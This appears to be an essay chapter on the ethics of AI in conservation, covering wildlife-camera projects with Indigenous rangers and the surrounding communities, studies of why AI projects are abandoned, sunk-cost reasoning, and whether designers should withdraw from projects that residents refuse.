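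The cameras produced far more pictures than the rangers could easily check. After extensive consultation about safeguards, the rangers and their research partners tried MegaDetector, an AI model that detects animals in photographs. Eco News reports that it reduced the number of images needing analysis from 925,088 to 172,290 and shortened processing from six months to two. The number of images fell by 81.4%, which Xinhua's *AI cuts wildlife monitoring workload for Indigenous rangers in Australia* (2026) describes as the cut in the image-processing workload, but the average time spent on data processing fell by about a fifth, from 52.6 to 41.8 hours a fortnight.

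The rangers used the time for land management, identifying species, recording local languages and running workshops. They still verify the results. Cara Penton, who works for both the rangers' organisation and Charles Darwin University, says that how the rangers use the data to make decisions about their land "is up to them". Suzanna Nabulwad, a senior ranger, says that looking at the images makes the job more interesting. A designer who cared only about speed might have automated this task too, and taken away work that the rangers enjoy and are paid for.

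Most of this account comes from a statement by Charles Darwin University, a partner in the project. The cameras are used to find quolls and tree-rats rather than poachers, and nobody goes to prison because of the pictures. The Traditional Owners also chose the aim themselves, so nobody had to deal with a refusal or hand over control. A wildlife authority that gave its cameras to a village would be giving up much more, because it might want the pictures for arrests.

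Other projects have started from similar principles. *Weaving ways of knowing in practice* (2024) describes a wildlife camera programme, developed with Magnetawan First Nation in Canada, that gives priority to the community's knowledge and values. In Australia's Kakadu National Park, rangers upload drone photographs to a dashboard that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, developed with them and Microsoft. The dashboard uses Microsoft's AI to identify magpie geese. Rangers in such an arrangement can decide what to photograph and what to do about the geese but may still depend on a company for the model. Designers who hand over a system therefore have to consider who will repair it and pay for it.

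### What community organisations say about AI projects

Many projects end without anyone deciding that they should. *Come to us first* (Lin, Karusala and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who had worked with AI teams on behalf of non-profits, international organisations and government agencies. The interviews covered 14 projects, in fields from agriculture to refugee aid, and only two of these had reached real use.

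Funders often chose the problem. One organisation submitted several ideas to a technology company, which picked one that was not the organisation's priority. The grant paid for three months of help from a student team, who published a paper about a model that nobody later used. A project to track bees in Indian cities had funding for one year but needed more time. In another project, staff measured grass at about a thousand points to train a model of grassland quality, but the technical support stopped when the money ran out.

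Both successful projects began with a community organisation. One built the farmers' chatbot, and the organisation insisted on training for its staff so that it could keep the chatbot running after its university partner left. The other helps government agencies detect misinformation during elections. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, because a more advanced tool would have needed highly trained analysts. The study's title comes from an interviewee who wished researchers would "come to us first" and ask what the organisation needed.

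Two out of 14 is only a rough guide to how often such projects succeed. Some of the projects were still running, so more may have come into use since. But Lin and colleagues found them through websites and reports, which probably over-represent successful projects, and only 14 of the 50 organisations they contacted replied.

The interviewees also represented organisations rather than residents. The study counts government agencies as community organisations, so the Uganda Wildlife Authority could qualify, even though residents may dispute its aims. The advice to designers to "come to us first" is good only if "us" includes the residents who use the forest paths.

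Many interviewees lowered their expectations as the work went on. People who had wanted a working product came to value the publicity or what they had learned. They may have been right to, since a failed project can clarify a problem. But people with few options learn to expect less in a similar way, so a partner's satisfaction at the end is weak evidence that the project was worthwhile.

### Why organisations abandon AI systems

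Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of 2,109 entries on AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. In 77 of them, the system had already been deployed. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the decisions, and feedback or protest from affected people, experts and others contributed to about half. Most of the affected people were therefore objecting to a system that was already in use. But the database collects public controversies, so it contains few projects that organisations quietly dropped during planning.

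In a survey, 28 AI practitioners described 12 abandoned projects and five that continued although the respondents thought they should have stopped. Across these 17 cases, respondents cited development problems, such as poor data, 14 times, a lack of resources nine times and ethical concerns only three times. Few had used any formal process to decide whether to build the system. The survey is small and its participants volunteered, but it suggests that a designer who wants to stop an unwanted project may persuade managers more easily by pointing to its cost than by raising ethical concerns.

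*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examines 40 cases in which organisations abandoned systems because of actual or potential harm. Campaigns against them went through six phases, sometimes more than once: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Early consultation would put dialogue first, before the system had caused any harm.

Stopping a system may not be final either, since Chappidi and Singh found that organisations often revive them. Malta halted a video surveillance programme called Safe City, and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Residents who get cameras removed should therefore ask what would allow the authority to bring them back, and get the answer in writing.

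### Grants, papers and money already spent

Suppose a camera project would cost £250,000 and bring benefits worth £100,000, after subtracting the burden on residents. It is not worth starting. But if the designers consult residents only after spending £200,000, finishing the project is worthwhile on the same figures, because the £200,000 is gone either way and another £50,000 would bring £100,000 of benefits. Consulting late therefore makes it harder for residents to stop the project, even if the designers never intended that.

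If finishing would cost £50,000 and the remaining benefits were worth only £30,000, the project would waste another £20,000. A team that continued because it had already spent so much would be committing the sunk-cost fallacy. If residents have a right to refuse what the project does to them, then even benefits that exceed the costs aren't enough to justify continuing.

Academic careers add to the pressure. Bondi and colleagues note that researchers can prepare traditional experiments in as little as a week, while a field deployment may take months or years and rarely earns corresponding credit from reviewers. This most affects doctoral students and academics without permanent posts. If a village refuses a project in the first month, the student working on it has little to put in a thesis. Some of these researchers may publish the model and leave before anyone uses it, as happened in several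 of the projects that Lin and colleagues studied. Others may rush into the field before the system is ready.

Funders could change this by offering a separate grant for consultation and paying it in full even if the answer is no. Journals could publish well-documented refusals. Researchers have some freedom too. Lin and colleagues describe how the team behind the Data Against Feminicide project chose not to apply for large grants early on so that it could first build relationships with its partners.

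### "If we withdraw, someone else will build a worse one"

Designers who doubt a project may stay because they expect a less careful replacement. Whether this makes sense depends partly on how likely the replacement is. Let h be the harm their own system would do, H the harm a replacement system would do, and q the chance that someone builds the replacement if they leave. Staying does less expected harm only if h is less than q × H. If the replacement would be twice as harmful, q has to be more than 50%. If q is 30%, leaving does less expected harm, because 0.3 × 2h is 0.6h, which is less than h.

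A wildlife authority can often find another supplier. EarthRanger is free, and *Geographical* reports that conservationists use it from Kenya to Patagonia. The African Wildlife Foundation's *Seeing the Unseen* describes its deployment, with European Union support, in the Bili-Uélé reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But fewer groups can build a model that predicts poaching, so a team that withdrew from that work might delay it.

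The replacement also has to be worse for residents, and a less accurate system isn't always worse for them. A poor forecast might lead to fewer arrests by sending rangers to empty valleys, but poor image recognition might send rangers after women carrying firewood.

Critics reply that taking part lends approval to the project, and there is some evidence for this. Staff interviewed by Lin and colleagues said that a partnership with a prestigious institution helped their organisations win funding, and one mentioned scientists from Oxford or Cambridge. A famous university that joins a project over residents' objections may therefore give the authority credibility in addition to code. Designers should count that credibility as part of h.

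Some philosophers think that no such sum can settle the question. Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought it mattered that George himself would be doing the work, not only how much harm each chemist would do. Every company can also make the argument for staying. If five companies each expect the others to build the system, all five may bid for a contract that none of them thinks should exist.

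The argument for staying to prevent a worse system is still reasonable in some cases. Designers who stay should be able to name what they will change, such as making the cameras delete every picture of a person within an hour. They should also tell the authority when they will publicly leave if the change isn't made. If guards still have the pictures after six months, the designers are helping to run the worse system they stayed to prevent.

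### Five questions to ask about a project

Designers can work through these questions in order:

1. Has somebody independent asked the people who would bear the burden, separately and safely?
2. What do those people still object to after explanations and trials?
3. Would another design, or a remedy without AI, meet the objection?
4. Would they accept the system under their own control, and would the designers be willing to give it to them?
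5. If they still refuse, does the project do something to them that they may refuse, and could a legitimate authority justify an override?

### Patrol prediction in Uganda

Researchers have asked residents around the two Ugandan parks about patrols, but not about patrol software or whether they would refuse it. WildFlow's developers should therefore delay their planned pilot at Murchison Falls until someone independent of the wildlife authority has asked residents about both.

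Residents' objections are likely to be about priorities and trust. To address them, the authority could start a village scout programme alongside the pilot, record crop raids as well as snares, and let an independent office hear complaints about rangers. Residents could run a map of crop damage themselves, but they probably could not take over the patrols because the authority is unlikely to give up its power of arrest. If residents accepted the revised plan, the designers could proceed.

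If residents still refused, reasonable people would disagree about whether the authority should proceed. Some would say that it has to consult residents but doesn't need their consent, because the patrols are lawful and already exist, and the software only changes where they go. Others would reply that the software is meant to send armed rangers to the places where people hunt, and that residents should have to agree to that.

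### Cameras in Corbett

The cameras around Corbett are already in the forest, so it is too late for early consultation. The stopping rule has to work for running systems as well as proposals.

The women told an outside researcher that they object both to what guards do with the pictures and to being watched at all. Software that deleted pictures of people might meet only the first objection. Giving control to a union of village women might reassure some of them. Until the women agree to an arrangement, the forest department should take the cameras off the paths they use and stop flying drones over them. It can keep counting tigers in parts of the reserve where the women don't go.

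The decision is harder if a camera beside a path could also warn the women about a tiger. Someone who gives most weight to their physical safety might keep the camera if it stored no pictures and sent its alerts to the village, while someone more concerned with their privacy would take it down. The women could decide for themselves, but they might disagree, and one camera covers everyone who walks past.

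### The elephant hunt

In the elephant scenario, suppose somebody has asked every group properly and nearly all of them still find the hunt acceptable. The dispute is about goals, so a trial of the cameras would not resolve it. Both sides might want elephants kept out of the maize, but an alarm for farmers would be a new project and might not prevent the hunt. Handing over the system would defeat the designers' purpose, since a tool that locates elephants is as useful to a hunter as to a ranger. The designers have no duty to supply such a tool. They should stop unless a legitimate government can justify overriding the community, perhaps because the herd is close to extinction.

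That conclusion is less secure if the designers replace the cameras with collars on the elephants. Collars photograph nobody, so the residents have a weaker claim to be left alone, although rangers would still follow the signals to the hunters. People who agree on every fact about the village and the elephants could still disagree about whether the designers should fit the collars. Someone who thinks killing an elephant is nearly as bad as killing a human being would want them fitted and would see the designers' departure as abandoning the animals, while someone who thinks that people who have lived with the herd for generations should decide how to treat it would want the designers to leave.
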